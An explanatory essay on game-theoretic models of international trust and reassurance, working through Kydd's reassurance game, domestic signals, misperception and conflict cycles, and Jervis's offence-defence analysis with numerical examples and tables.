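Two governments can learn from a joint weapons test whether attacking pays, but not what the other wants. If they trust each other too little, both defect in Kydd's one-round game whatever their type, so neither learns anything about the other. They can learn more only if the two types behave differently. Kydd's solution is to add an earlier round, usually about something less important.

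### The reassurance game

In the version that Yoder and Haynes describe, two players choose simultaneously whether to cooperate, see each other's move, revise their beliefs and choose again. The second-round payoffs are the usual ones: R=2 and T=1 for the trustworthy type, R=1 and T=2 for the untrustworthy type, and P=0 and S=−1 for both. The first-round payoffs are these numbers multiplied by a stakes factor, a. If a is 0.1, the first round matters a tenth as much as the second.

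Suppose both sides start with the same level of trust, t, below 1/2. They can learn the most about each other if trustworthy players cooperate in the first round and untrustworthy ones defect, because each player's first move then reveals their type. In the second round, a trustworthy player cooperates if both sides cooperated in the first, and defects otherwise. These strategies form what game theorists call a separating equilibrium if neither type would do better by behaving like the other in the first round.

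A trustworthy player who cooperates in the first round gains a, compared with defecting, if the other player is trustworthy, and loses a if not. On average this costs her a(1 − t) − at, or a(1 − 2t). In return she has a probability t of getting 2 in the second round, which she would have forfeited by defecting. She therefore cooperates if a(1 − 2t) is no more than 2t, which means

a ≤ 2t / (1 − 2t).

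For an untrustworthy player, cooperating in the first round costs a whatever the other does. Against a cooperator he gets a instead of 2a, and against a defector he gets −a instead of 0. His reward for pretending is also 2 with probability t, because he can exploit a trustworthy partner in the second round. He defects openly if

a ≥ 2t.

The stakes of the first round must therefore lie between 2t and 2t/(1 − 2t).

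| Initial trust | Lowest stakes that work | Highest stakes that work | Highest exceeds lowest by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.80 | 4.00 | 400% |
| 33% | 0.67 | 2.00 | 200% |
| 25% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.25 | 25% |
| 5% | 0.100 | 0.111 | 11% |
| 1% | 0.0200 | 0.0204 | 2% |

If the stakes are too high, both types defect in both rounds. If they are too low, untrustworthy players sometimes cooperate in the hope of a bigger gain later, so cooperation is weaker evidence of good intentions. If trust is 1/2 or more, the stakes have no upper limit, because a trustworthy player would cooperate in the first round even if there were no second. But if the stakes are low, both types cooperate in the first round, so the trustworthy player learns nothing about her partner. She cooperates again because her initial trust was high enough, and an untrustworthy partner exploits her in the second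 round, when it matters more.

### Too cheap to inform, or too dangerous to send

Kydd concluded that security seekers can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with" (quoted in Yoder and Haynes). The formulas support this conclusion, since the upper limit on the stakes is above the lower one whenever trust is greater than zero. Even at 1% trust, there are stakes at which the two types behave differently.

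Offensive realists reply that real signals are almost always too large or too small. A frightened state won't risk a gesture that would be dangerous if the other side were hostile, while a greedy state can easily copy a safe one. Yoder and Haynes call this the Goldilocks problem, and the table shows why it is serious for bitter rivals. At 33% trust, the first step can be anywhere from two-thirds to twice as important as the second. At 5%, it must be just over a tenth as important, with almost no room for error.

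The game also assumes that both sides know exactly how much trust there is. Suppose a government is unsure whether trust is 5% or 6%. The workable stakes are 0.100 to 0.111 at 5% and 0.120 to 0.136 at 6%, so no single gesture works at both levels. Stakes set for 5% would be low enough to tempt impostors if trust were 6%, and stakes set for 6% would be high enough to frighten off security seekers if trust were 5%. At higher levels of trust, the ranges overlap widely, so a gesture with stakes of 1 works at any level between 25% and 50%.

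If A's trust in B is 33% and B's trust in A is 5%, the first round has to matter much less to B than to A. Yoder and Haynes note that unequal trust doesn't change the main results of Kydd's model, but diplomats would have to find an exchange in which the more suspicious side risks less.

Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that a state usually has to make itself more vulnerable to show through its military choices that it is peaceful. Defensive realists hoped this would matter less when defence is easier than attack and observers can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Montgomery replies that in those conditions every state has reason to buy defensive weapons, so buying them reveals little, and a state would have to make large concessions to prove its motives. He finds only one favourable case, when the two kinds of weapon are distinguishable but neither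 has the advantage. A security seeker can then choose defence without becoming less safe, while an aggressor who did the same would give up something it wanted.

The reassurance game partly supports Montgomery. If better defences halve the loss from being exploited, so that S is −0.5 for both types, the workable stakes at 5% trust rise from 0.100–0.111 to about 0.19–0.24. The concession must be about twice as large, as Montgomery says, but the range is proportionally wider and each unit of concession is less dangerous. Strong defences are therefore an obstacle mainly when a state has no large enough concession to offer.

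Kydd's claim also depends on how much the untrustworthy type gains from exploitation. The central result of *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) is that reassurance is possible if trustworthy players are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. The payoffs above meet this condition because the second-round prize is 2 for both types and the untrustworthy type loses more by pretending. If exploiting a partner were worth 3 to that type instead of 2, the lowest workable stakes would be 3t/(1 + t). At 5% trust this is 0.143, above the upper limit of 0.111, so no first round would fully separate the types. Full separation would require trust of at least 12.5%.

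The claim that reassurance can work at any level of mistrust is thus correct for one set of payoffs but not in general. The objection that signals are never the right size is also too strong, since many sizes would work at 25% or 33% trust. In Yoder and Haynes's own laboratory test, low initial trust made reassurance much less successful. This supports the view that the range of workable signals shrinks as trust falls more than it supports either extreme.

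### Relationships that start small

Kydd's game ends after the second round, which makes pretending to be trustworthy unusually attractive. An impostor has to cooperate only once before getting the same second-round payoff as a trustworthy player. Suppose instead that ten rounds at full stakes follow the first. Two trustworthy players would each get 2 per round, or 20 in all. An impostor would do best by cooperating for nine rounds at 1 each and exploiting his partner in the last, for a total of 11. The stakes of the first round must then lie between 11t and 20t/(1 − 2t). At 5% trust that is 0.55 to 1.11, so the highest workable stakes are twice the lowest, instead of 11% above them as in the two-round game. Rivals who expect a long relationship can therefore take a bigger first step and don't have to choose its size as precisely.

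Economists have studied such relationships in business, where one party can raise the stakes little by little. *Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) models a manager who chooses in each period how much to entrust to a worker, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the worker cooperates, both earn an amount proportional to that level. If he betrays her, he gains x times the level, she loses c times the level, and the relationship ends. Only he knows x. A good worker's x is low enough that lasting cooperation is worth more to him than betrayal, whereas a bad worker will betray her sooner or later.

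In Hua and Watson's numerical example, lasting cooperation at the highest level is worth about 10.5 to each side. If the manager could choose only between full trust and none, every bad worker would betray her at the first opportunity. She should then trust a worker only if the probability that he is good is above c/(c + 10.5), which is about 66% when c is 20. This is the first mover's trust threshold in another form. But Hua and Watson show that if she can start small, the relationship is viable however few good workers there are. Watson had already reached the same conclusion in 1999 and 2002, using a simpler model with one bad type on each side.

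Starting small works because bad workers betray her at different times. Those with the most to gain from betrayal are the least willing to wait, so they betray her first, while the level is still low. Meanwhile, she earns something from all the others, good and bad. With c at 20, she breaks even in any period in which one worker in 21 betrays her. If only 10% of workers are good, about 48 such periods would leave only the good ones. The initial level has to be low enough to keep rising for that many periods.

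She also has to raise the level slowly, because a bad worker who expects a large increase will wait for it before betraying her. In the same example, a worker for whom betrayal brings 30 times the current level will wait if the next rise is more than about 7%. One for whom it brings 11.5 times the current level will wait for a rise of just over 0.9%. Kydd's game has a lower limit on stakes for the same reason, since an impostor prefers to wait if the first step is too small compared with the second.

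A gradual plan is hard to stick to, however. Suppose the manager starts at a level so low, and raises it so slowly, that all bad workers betray her in the first period. A worker who cooperates in that period must then be good, so the manager has reason to skip the remaining steps and trust him fully. But if bad workers foresee this, they will cooperate in the first period too. In another plan, all bad workers wait until the level reaches its maximum, so she has reason to stall just before it does. Hua and Watson therefore look for plans that she would never want to change along the way. They find some, and in these the level still starts low and gradually reaches its maximum.

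After a successful first agreement, government leaders may also be tempted to move straight to the largest one, and a rival who expects this has more reason to honor the first. The comparison has limits, because the manager can lose at most c times a level she chose herself. A state may not be able to limit its losses this way, and its rival is also unsure whether to trust it.

Hua and Watson trace the idea to two earlier models. In Joel Sobel's 1985 model, a lender does not know whether the borrower is a friend or an enemy, and the loans gradually grow. Ghosh and Ray (1996) modeled a community in which people can leave a partner and find another who knows nothing of their past. Starting small with every new partner there also makes cheating less attractive, because a cheat has to go back to the low level each time.

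### When the first step cannot be small

States may have few steps of the right size to choose from. The political scientists Michael Goldfien, Michael Joseph and Roseanne McManus propose a different kind of step in *The Domestic Sources of International Trust* (2026), which Penn State announced in *McManus Publishes Article in APSR*. They argue that a state's policies at home can build a rival's trust more safely than arms reductions can.

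They begin with a version of Kydd's game in which the two rounds are equally important. In that version there is a minimum level of trust below which both sides defect in both rounds, and no other equilibrium exists. The result seems to contradict Kydd, but the difference comes from fixing the stakes. With the payoffs used here and a equal to 1, the upper limit on the stakes requires t to be at least 1/4. More generally, a trustworthy player needs trust of at least

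a / (2 + 2a),

which is 1/3 when a is 2 and about 4.5% when a is 0.1. If the players can make a as small as they like, the minimum falls toward zero, as Kydd says.

The dispute is therefore about whether governments can choose the stakes. Goldfien, Joseph and McManus doubt that governments can set them precisely enough. A rival's forces change all the time, so outsiders may not notice that a few missiles are gone, and they will find it even harder to judge how much those missiles mattered.

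Domestic policies can avoid the problem because their results often depend little on what the rival does. A government puts itself in danger if it cuts its army while its rival arms, but reforming its welfare system or land laws brings much the same benefits and drawbacks whatever the rival does. The article calls this payoff independence and treats it as a matter of degree. Press freedom, for example, is only moderately independent, because a foreign power could use a free press to spread propaganda.

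In the running example, suppose a share i of a player's first-round payoff is fixed at what she would get if the rival cooperated, and the rest depends on the rival's actual move. For a trustworthy player, this has the same effect as more confidence that the rival will cooperate, so she expects to lose less by taking the first step. For an untrustworthy player, cooperating still lowers her payoff by a.

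| Independent share i | Minimum trust when a = 1 | Workable stakes at 5% trust |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.10 to 0.11 |
| 0.25 | 14% | 0.10 to 0.24 |
| 0.4 | 6% | 0.10 to 0.71 |
| 0.5 | none | 0.10 or more |

When half of the payoff is independent, a trustworthy player loses nothing by cooperating, even if she is certain that her rival will exploit her. In general, this happens when the independent share is (P − S)/((P − S) + (R − T)), which is also the trust threshold in a stag hunt. The share is 0.45 with the payoffs in Goldfien, Joseph and McManus's illustrations.

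Above that share, the stakes have no upper limit, so a government that faces deep distrust can begin with a sweeping reform rather than small gestures. An untrustworthy government can also no longer excuse its failure to cooperate by claiming that it was only afraid of being cheated.

Independence is useful only if domestic and foreign aims are correlated. A new speed limit is fully independent but reveals nothing about a state's foreign policy. Goldfien, Joseph and McManus find that a moderate correlation is enough, though a stronger one gives the rival more information. Illiberal policies can also reassure a rival. After the Egyptian president Gamal Abdel Nasser cracked down on communists at home in 1958, American officials began to repair relations with him. The same policy can reassure one country and alarm another. A Turkish government that gave Islam a larger role in public life might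 seem less cooperative to European analysts but more cooperative to analysts in Islamist states.

Suppose a state has 5% trust in its rival and believes that 80% of trustworthy governments and 20% of untrustworthy ones would want a certain reform. By Bayes' rule, seeing the reform should raise its trust to about 17%. That is still too little for cooperation at full stakes. But if the other side's trust also reaches 17%, the workable stakes for a first international step go from 0.100–0.111 to 0.35–0.53, which makes a modest arms agreement much easier to design. Goldfien, Joseph and McManus expect domestic and international acts to work together in this way, and argue that Soviet reforms helped make the 1987 arms treaty possible.

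### When only one side opens

In most reassurance models, both sides take the first step together. Goldfien, Joseph and McManus also find an equilibrium in which one side cooperates in the first round even though it knows the other will not. This can happen when the side that cooperates first has moderate trust in the other and can take a largely independent step, while the other side is very distrustful and has only risky steps available.

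Suppose B's trust in A is 60%, B's reform is 1.5 times as important to it as the second round, and 0.4 of its payoff from the reform does not depend on what A does. A trustworthy B loses 0.3 by reforming while A holds back. But the reform makes A certain that B is trustworthy, so a trustworthy A will cooperate in the second round. B can expect 0.8 from that round, so it reforms. An untrustworthy B would lose 1.5 by reforming and could expect only 1.2 from exploiting A later, so it does not reform. A can therefore wait without risk and still learn whether B is trustworthy.

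B learns nothing about A in the first round, because both types of A hold back. B's trust in A must therefore be high enough from the start to support cooperation in the second round, but not so high that an untrustworthy B would also reform in the hope of exploiting A. In this example, B's trust must be between 50% and 75%.

Goldfien, Joseph and McManus see such an opening in South Korea in 1961, after a military coup led by Park Chung-hee. Park once had communist ties, and American intelligence analysts could not rule out that he was still a communist agent. Washington disavowed the coup and waited. The new government suppressed communists and began an authoritarian programme of economic modernisation. By October the American ambassador reported that it "offers much hope", and President Kennedy received Park at the White House before the end of the year.

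The order of events fits the model, but Park's policies may not have been independent. He wanted American support, and suppressing communists may have helped him win it. The signal could still have been informative, because a secret communist would have hurt himself by destroying his own allies. South Korea was also a client of the United States rather than a rival, so the case is weak evidence that enemies can begin in the same way.

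### Why reassuring is harder than threatening

Rivals also use signals to show that they are ready to fight. Most scholars accept that states can do this, but many doubt that states can show peaceful intentions. Yoder (2026) examines why in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*. In coercive bargaining, two states already know that they want the same thing, such as a piece of territory, and each tries to seem more determined to have it. In reassurance, a state tries to show that its goals are compatible with the other's. Yoder finds three differences that make reassurance harder, though not impossible.

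A rising state with hostile aims has good reason to behave well while it is weak, because its rival might otherwise act to stop its rise. Its good behaviour is therefore poor evidence of what it will do later. Its threats to fight are more believable, since it will become more willing to fight as it grows stronger. Yoder suggests that this is why American observers found it hard to judge China's intentions in the early 2000s. China had cooperated with institutions led by the United States, but a hostile China would probably have done so too.

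A power shift of this kind can leave no workable stakes in Kydd's game. Suppose the untrustworthy side will be so much stronger by the second round that exploitation is worth 4 to it instead of 2. The lowest workable stakes double to 4t, while the highest remain 2t/(1 − 2t). Even if the two sides can choose a first step of any size, a workable one then exists only if trust is at least 25%.

The second difference is that honest signals require more sacrifice in reassurance. A leader who intends to fight can promise it publicly without losing anything, because voters would punish her only if she backed down. But voters may not mind if she breaks a promise of restraint, so that promise convinces nobody abroad. More convincing signals, such as cutting forces, can leave even a peaceful state exposed to third parties. If such a step reduced the state's payoff by 0.2 whatever its rival did, a state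 with less than 10% trust would not take it, since the most it could expect in return is 2t.

Support for international institutions has a similar drawback. A state that likes the existing order may still leave others to support it, and then looks like a state that wants to overturn it. Yoder gives the example of the United States in the late nineteenth century, whose protectionism made it hard for Britain to tell whether the Americans shared its preference for open trade.

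The third difference is that the other side may not know which goal is behind a state's behaviour. China's claims in the South China Sea could be about natural resources, military power in the region, control of shipping or national identity. American officials have much more reason to worry about some of these goals than others, and a hostile China would want them to believe it was pursuing the harmless ones. In coercive bargaining, by contrast, a state gains by being clear about its priorities. In the 1960s, the United States signalled that it would not fight over Czechoslovakia, which made its commitment to Berlin more believable.

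This ambiguity is a particular problem for domestic signals. A government might free its economy because it has given up on expansion, or because it wants to pay for a stronger army later. The policy is safe to adopt because it is independent of foreign affairs, but for the same reason governments of both kinds have more reasons of their own to adopt it.

Yoder describes two ways a declining state can make a rising one's behaviour more informative. It can withdraw from a region, which gives a hostile state less reason to hide its aims there. Or it can hedge, containing the rising state to a limited extent however that state behaves, which reduces the reward for pretending to be peaceful. In the example above, suppose hedging cut the value of later exploitation from 4 to 3 and the value a trustworthy state gets from mutual cooperation from 2 to 1.8. The minimum trust needed would fall from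 25% to 20%. If hedging instead cut the value of mutual cooperation to 1.4, the minimum would rise to about 27%, making reassurance harder.

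## What happens when peaceful acts are misread?

A reassuring gesture works only if the other side recognises it. In the reassurance game, each player sees the other's move correctly, but a real government may mistake a routine military exercise for preparation for war. Kydd's *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997) shows that suspicion can grow between rivals even without the psychological bias that scholars have often blamed for it. In its model of an arms race, each state privately gathers intelligence about the other's motives, and the intelligence is sometimes wrong. Some security seekers therefore trust their rival and others fear it, and no state knows whether its rival trusts or fears it. Fearful security seekers and greedy states both build weapons, so a rational observer who sees a build-up should become more suspicious. Weak states, and states with a great deal to lose from arms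 races and wars, are the most likely to hold back from building weapons to show that they are peaceful.

In Kydd's model, states misjudge each other's motives. Acemoglu and Wolitzky instead study what they call misperception, in which one state cooperates but the other sees a hostile act. The cause might be a false report, or a local commander who was more aggressive than his government wanted.

### The risk of moving first

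In the basic game, A moves first and B replies. B misreads a peaceful move as hostile with probability m, but never mistakes a hostile move for a peaceful one. So if B sees a peaceful move, it knows that A is trustworthy, and a trustworthy B cooperates.

Suppose B answers apparent hostility with hostility. B then returns A's cooperation only if B is trustworthy and also reads the move correctly, which has probability p(1 − m), where p is A's trust in B. Replacing p with p(1 − m) in the first mover's usual condition, p > (P − S) / (R − S), gives the threshold

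p > (P − S) / ((1 − m)(R − S)).

With R=2, T=1, P=0 and S=−1, the threshold rises with m as follows:

| Chance of misreading, m | Trust the first mover needs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.05 | 0.35 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 |
| 0.2 | 0.42 |
| 1/3 | 0.50 |
| 1/2 | 0.67 |

When the two sides choose simultaneously, each needs 50% trust, so moving in turn makes cooperation easier for the first mover only if m is below 1/3. In general, this limit on m is (T − P)/(R − S). If m is above 2/3 in this example, even complete trust is not enough for the first mover to cooperate.

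Whether B retaliates depends on how much it trusted A beforehand. Suppose B's trust was 80% and the chance m that a peaceful act appears hostile is 5%. Out of 100 first movers, 80 are trustworthy and 4 of those appear hostile by mistake, while all 20 untrustworthy ones appear hostile. If A appears hostile, B's trust therefore falls to 4/24, or about 17%. B still doesn't know what A actually did, so it needs 50% trust to cooperate, as in the simultaneous game. Its trust is now below that, so it defects.

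More frequent errors can sometimes prevent retaliation, because B then takes apparent hostility less seriously. With 80% trust, B overlooks apparent hostility once m is above 25%. Two trustworthy states with that much trust in each other would clash by accident 20% of the time if m were 20%, but never if m were 30%. However, B would also overlook real hostility, so untrustworthy states could exploit B.

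A very tolerant B can also tempt a wary A to defect. Suppose m is 10%, B has 95% trust in A, and A has 45% trust in B. If B overlooked apparent hostility, a trustworthy A would expect 0.35 from cooperating and 0.45 from defecting, so it would defect. But if B expected A to defect, it would stop being tolerant, and A would then do better by cooperating. In the only equilibrium, A sometimes defects and B sometimes retaliates, each at random.

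### Errors that both sides can see

Acemoglu and Wolitzky then repeat the game, with A moving first in odd rounds and B in even ones. Each side's type stays the same throughout, and errors are independent across rounds. They assume that each player cares only about the current round, so nobody cooperates just to learn about the other side or to build a reputation. The examples below use the running stag hunt, with 80% initial trust on both sides and a 5% chance of misreading. In these examples, the first mover needs 35% trust to cooperate.

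In the first repeated version, both sides learn how the second mover read each opening move. Suppose A and B are both trustworthy and B misreads A's cooperation in round 1. B's trust falls to 17%, so B defects when it moves first in round 2. A knows about the misreading, so it knows that even a trustworthy B would defect now. A learns nothing new from the defection, so its trust stays at 80% and it cooperates again in round 3.

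B has a 95% chance of reading this second attempt correctly. If B misreads it too, A keeps trying, and the chance that B misreads three further attempts in a row is 1 in 8,000. Once B reads an attempt correctly, B knows that A is trustworthy. B then cooperates whenever it moves first, until A has also seen a peaceful move. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that two trustworthy players always reach lasting peace in this version.

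### How a hidden error becomes a trap

It is usually more realistic to assume that a state cannot tell how its rival read its actions. In the second version, only the second mover knows what it saw. The same error in round 1 now has very different consequences:

1. A cooperates in round 1, and B misreads the move. B's trust falls from 80% to 17%, and B defects in reply.
2. B moves first in round 2 and defects, because 17% is below the 35% it needs. A can think of two innocent explanations. B may have misread A in round 1, which has a probability of 5%, or B may have cooperated just now and A misread it, which has a probability of 4.75%. A trustworthy B would therefore appear hostile 9.75% of the time, and an untrustworthy B always would. A's trust falls from 80% to 28%, and A defects in reply.
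3. A moves first in round 3. Its trust is also below 35% now, so it defects.
4. B sees a hostile move, but even a trustworthy A would have defected after round 2, so B learns nothing. Its trust stays at 17%, and it defects in round 4. Nothing that A sees from then on raises its trust in B.

Both sides defect in every round after the first and get 0 per round instead of 2, although both are trustworthy. If A had known about B's error, it would have made allowances for B's hostility and tried again. Acemoglu and Wolitzky think the two sides in a long conflict typically disagree about who started it. They quote Richard English, a historian of the Irish Republican Army: "Everyone claims to be reacting appropriately to someone else's violence."

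In this version, only an error in the first round leads to permanent conflict. If B reads A's first move correctly, it knows from then on that A is trustworthy, and its later attempts to cooperate will eventually repair any misunderstanding. Two trustworthy states therefore have a 5% chance of ending up in permanent conflict.

The trap also requires errors to be rare enough. If m were 10%, A would more readily excuse B's hostility in round 2. Its trust would fall only to 43%, above the 37% it would then need, so it would try again. Even if m were 5%, A would try again if its trust had started above about 85%.

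The assumption that players ignore the future matters a great deal. Cooperating in round 3 would lower A's expected payoff in that round by 0.2. But there is a 27% chance that B is trustworthy and reads the move correctly, in which case B will cooperate in round 4. This chance raises A's expected payoff by about 0.5 in round 4 alone. If A gave the next round even half as much weight as the current one, it would cooperate in round 3.

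Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that leaders who look further ahead, or whose gestures are hard to misread, could break a trap in this way. Their example is Nelson Mandela, who wore the jersey of South Africa's rugby team, long associated with apartheid, at the 1995 World Cup. They leave a formal treatment of such leaders to future work.

### Short memory and cycles of conflict

To explain why most conflicts eventually end, *Cycles of Conflict* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2014) models two groups that meet over many generations. Each generation knows only how the other group's most recent opening move looked. If the move looked hostile, that generation can't tell whether the conflict began in the previous round or long ago.

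Hostility is strong evidence of bad intentions at first, when an error has had few chances to start a conflict, but it becomes weaker evidence as those chances add up. In the example with 80% initial trust and a 5% chance of misreading, a player who sees hostility has 17% trust after one round, 28% after two and 36% after three. Since 36% is just enough for cooperation, a trustworthy first mover in round 4 cooperates whatever she has seen. Everyone knows this, so a move that appears hostile in that round is strong evidence against her group. The cycle then starts again, so conflicts begin at random times but end on a fixed schedule.

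The schedule is fixed only because every player knows what round it is. If they don't, a trustworthy player who has seen hostility cooperates in her next opening move with a constant probability, about 34% in this example. Irregular cycles also occur if players remember any fixed number of recent moves or of old grievances. In each case, permanent conflict between trustworthy groups is impossible for the same reason. If it were certain to develop eventually, players would learn nothing about the other group from seeing conflict, so trust would return to 80% and someone would cooperate.

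Acemoglu and Wolitzky see this pattern in Colombia, where Liberals and Conservatives fought a series of civil wars between 1851 and 1902 and again from the 1940s. A power-sharing agreement ended the fighting between them in 1957. Hard-liners such as the Conservative Laureano Gómez led the effort to reach it, which suggests that the two sides' preferences had not softened. But sharing power limits what a party can lose by trusting its opponent, so the agreement may have worked by reducing the trust that cooperation required, rather than because the parties had come to think their conflict might have started by accident.

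### How much conflict is tragic?

Kydd expected few conflicts to be tragic (between two security seekers), "especially as information improves". A simplified version of his one-round model shows why. Suppose 80% of states are trustworthy and each state has a 5% chance of misjudging whether its rival is trustworthy. Two trustworthy states come into conflict only if at least one misjudges the other, which happens in about 6% of all pairs. Another 36% of pairs include an untrustworthy state and always come into conflict. About 15% of conflicts are therefore tragic. If the chance of misjudgment is only 1%, the share falls to about 3%.

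In the model with short memory, better information helps much less. Errors start fewer conflicts when they are rarer, but each conflict lasts longer because people are slower to suspect a mistake. With 80% initial trust and the running payoffs, two trustworthy groups would fare as follows:

| Chance of misreading | Rounds between fresh starts | Share of rounds in conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 9.7% |
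| 1% | 14 | 7.2% |
| 0.1% | 134 | 6.5% |

As errors become still rarer, the share approaches 6.4% rather than zero. It would approach 28% with 50% initial trust and about 1% with 95%. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that conflict between trustworthy groups disappears if errors and initial mistrust both approach zero, but not if only errors do.

In their later work, Acemoglu and Wolitzky conclude that this result is closer to the views of Waltz and Mearsheimer, who thought tragic conflict was common, than to Kydd's. This is only partly right, because their result concerns how much of the time two trustworthy groups spend in conflict, whereas Kydd predicted the share of all conflicts that are tragic. With 80% initial trust, independent types and almost no errors, trustworthy pairs account for only about 10% of all rounds of conflict, because pairs with an untrustworthy member are always in conflict.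 If being exploited were worse, with an S of −3, the share would be about 26%. Kydd's claim that tragic conflicts are a minority therefore still holds in these examples, but his claim that better information makes them ever rarer does not.

Even the second point depends on short memory. When players remember everything, the chance that two trustworthy states become trapped equals the chance that the first move is misread, which approaches zero as errors become rare. Governments keep archives, so their memory is longer than the model assumes, but archives seldom record how the other side interpreted an event.

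Acemoglu and Wolitzky argue that mediators and international organisations may do little to reduce conflict overall if they only reduce the number of errors, because the conflicts that still begin will last longer. They can do more if they also reduce mistrust. They can also help each side learn how the other has read its actions, which makes hidden errors visible.

### Reassurance after an alarm

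Gyarmathy and Lukyanov add messages to the model with short memory. In each round, an older member of one group meets a younger member of the other. The older player remembers how the younger player's group last appeared to behave, and can give up some of their payoff to send a private message of reassurance before both choose simultaneously. Players sometimes mistake hostile acts for peaceful ones, as well as the reverse.

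In the equilibrium that Gyarmathy and Lukyanov describe, the only trustworthy players who send the message are those who remember an alarming act, and they send it only some of the time. Untrustworthy players send it too, just often enough to leave the recipient's trust exactly at the threshold. Sending the message can't reduce the sender's payoff by more than R − P multiplied by the sender's trust in the other group. With 28% trust and the running payoffs, the limit is 0.56.

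They conclude that reassurance prevents some conflicts but does not shorten the others. A conflict ends only when someone mistakes a hostile act for a peaceful one, which takes 20 rounds on average if the chance of error is 5%.

However, the proof of this equilibrium contains a mistake. According to the proof, a player with a peaceful memory has less to gain from sending the message than an alarmed one. In fact she has more to gain, because the message is useful only if the recipient is trustworthy, and she thinks this is more likely. If the alarmed player is indifferent between sending the message and staying silent, as the equilibrium requires, the player with a peaceful memory would strictly prefer to send it. It is still plausible that private reassurance prevents some conflicts, but the model does not establish this.

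Gyarmathy and Lukyanov's results about leaks are easier to defend. Suppose a message and its outcome might become public. If both sides cooperated, everyone learns that both groups are trustworthy, since untrustworthy players never cooperate, and peace can then last indefinitely. If the attempt failed, everyone may expect defection from then on. Because the players choose simultaneously, that expectation can keep even two trustworthy groups in conflict. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's version with visible errors, players move in turn, so a side that still trusts the other can restart cooperation by itself. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov recommend private talks unless there is good reason to expect the public to build on a first success.

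## How can the required level of trust be lowered?

Private talks and peaceful gestures can raise one side's trust in the other. Rivals who cannot raise it far enough can change the payoffs instead, so that the trust they already have is enough. When two states choose at the same time, a trustworthy one should cooperate if

p > (P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T)),

where p is the chance that the other will cooperate. The right-hand side falls if S or R goes up, or if T or P goes down.

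### Four ways to change the payoffs

Suppose exploitation does more harm than in the running stag hunt, so that R=2, T=1, P=0 and S=−2. The threshold is then 2/3. Raising S to −1 lowers it to 1/2. From there, a change in any one of the other payoffs can lower it to 1/3:

| Change | R | T | P | S | Threshold | Possible measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 2/3 | |
| Less harm from exploitation | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1/2 | Fortifications, protected forces, early warning |
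| The same, with less to gain by exploiting | 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1/3 | Penalties for cheating, inspection |
| The same, with more to gain together | 3 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1/3 | Trade or joint projects that a cheat would lose |
| The same, with a worse result if both defect | 2 | 1 | −0.5 | −1 | 1/3 | Anything that makes arms races and wars costlier |

Jervis thought that the fear of exploitation, S, drives the security dilemma most strongly. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does instead of acting on the first ambiguous sign of danger. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was safe behind the sea and could be relaxed about trouble on the Continent. Austria had strong neighbours on all sides, and if it waited for an aggressor to show its intentions, it might have been too late to respond.

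Raising S also lowers the required level of trust when states act in turn and the second mover answers hostility with hostility. The first mover's threshold, (P − S)/(R − S), falls from 1/2 to 1/3 when S rises from −2 to −1, but lowering T does not change it.

A state may even want to raise its rival's S. Around 1960, some American analysts argued that both sides would benefit if the Soviet Union protected its missiles against attack, because a less vulnerable rival can cooperate at less risk. But such a rival is also harder to coerce. If a state instead protects itself by having more arms than everyone else, it makes other states more vulnerable, so cooperation becomes riskier for them.

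Penalties lower T, and large ones can make an untrustworthy state prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator. Without a penalty, such a state has T=2, R=1, P=0 and S=−1. A penalty of 1.5 for exploiting a cooperator would reduce its T to 0.5, below R, and it would then cooperate if it were at least 2/3 sure that the other side would too. But no authority above states can impose this penalty, and often the only one they face is a bad reputation. After 1871, Bismarck wanted other powers to help him preserve the peace, but Jervis notes that their mistrust from his earlier wars made this harder.

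Larger gains from cooperation lower the required level of trust only if a cheat would lose them, because otherwise T rises along with R. Jervis gives the example of a railway between Ethiopia and the French-ruled Territory of Afars and Issas, now Djibouti. Ethiopia wanted a guarantee that the territory would not join a hostile alliance after independence. A spokesman replied that the railway was the best possible guarantee, because the territory could not do without the revenue. Such ties do not always prevent war, however, as the United States was Japan's most important trading partner before the two countries went to war in 1941.

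Lowering P is riskier. If P falls below S, a trustworthy state does better by cooperating whatever its rival does, so it needs no trust. But if its rival still prefers T to R, the rival's payoffs are those of Chicken, a game in which each side wants to exploit the other but fears mutual defection most. The rival can gain by threatening to defect, because the other side will give way to avoid mutual defection. Jervis cites Charles de Gaulle, who won concessions by threatening to break up the European Common Market. A state that lowers P by making threats may also look aggressive, so its rival may trust it less even though the rival needs less trust to cooperate.

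### Offence, defence and Jervis's four cases

Military technology and geography affect both S and T. Jervis says that the offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. This makes attacking first more profitable and waiting more dangerous. For example, if R=2 and P=0, the threshold is 80% when the offence has the advantage (T=1.5, S=−2) and 25% when the defence does (T=0.5, S=−0.5).

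The offence-defence balance has two aspects. The first, which affects arms races, is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attacking forces. The second, which affects crises, is whether a state, with the forces it already has, does better to strike first or to wait.

Jervis's other variable is whether observers can tell offensive weapons and policies from defensive ones. If they can, a security seeker can protect itself without alarming its neighbours and show that it is different from an aggressor. An aggressor also gives warning, because it has to build offensive weapons before it attacks. The two variables together give four cases:

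| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offence and defence look alike | Doubly dangerous. Security seekers arm and behave like aggressors. | The dilemma remains, but states can often be secure at the same time. |
| Offence and defence look different | No dilemma, but aggression may be easy. States get some warning. | Doubly stable. |

In Jervis's view, most periods of history come closest to the top right case, since attacking is usually harder than defending but armies can do both. Europe's leaders before the First World War believed they were in the top left case, because Bismarck's quick victories had convinced them that the offence had the advantage. They were wrong, since trenches and machine guns gave the advantage to the defence. Jervis thinks the technology of the time would have produced the doubly stable case if they had understood it. Leaders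 act on the payoffs they believe they face, so better knowledge of a weapon can lower the required level of trust as much as a change in the weapon itself.

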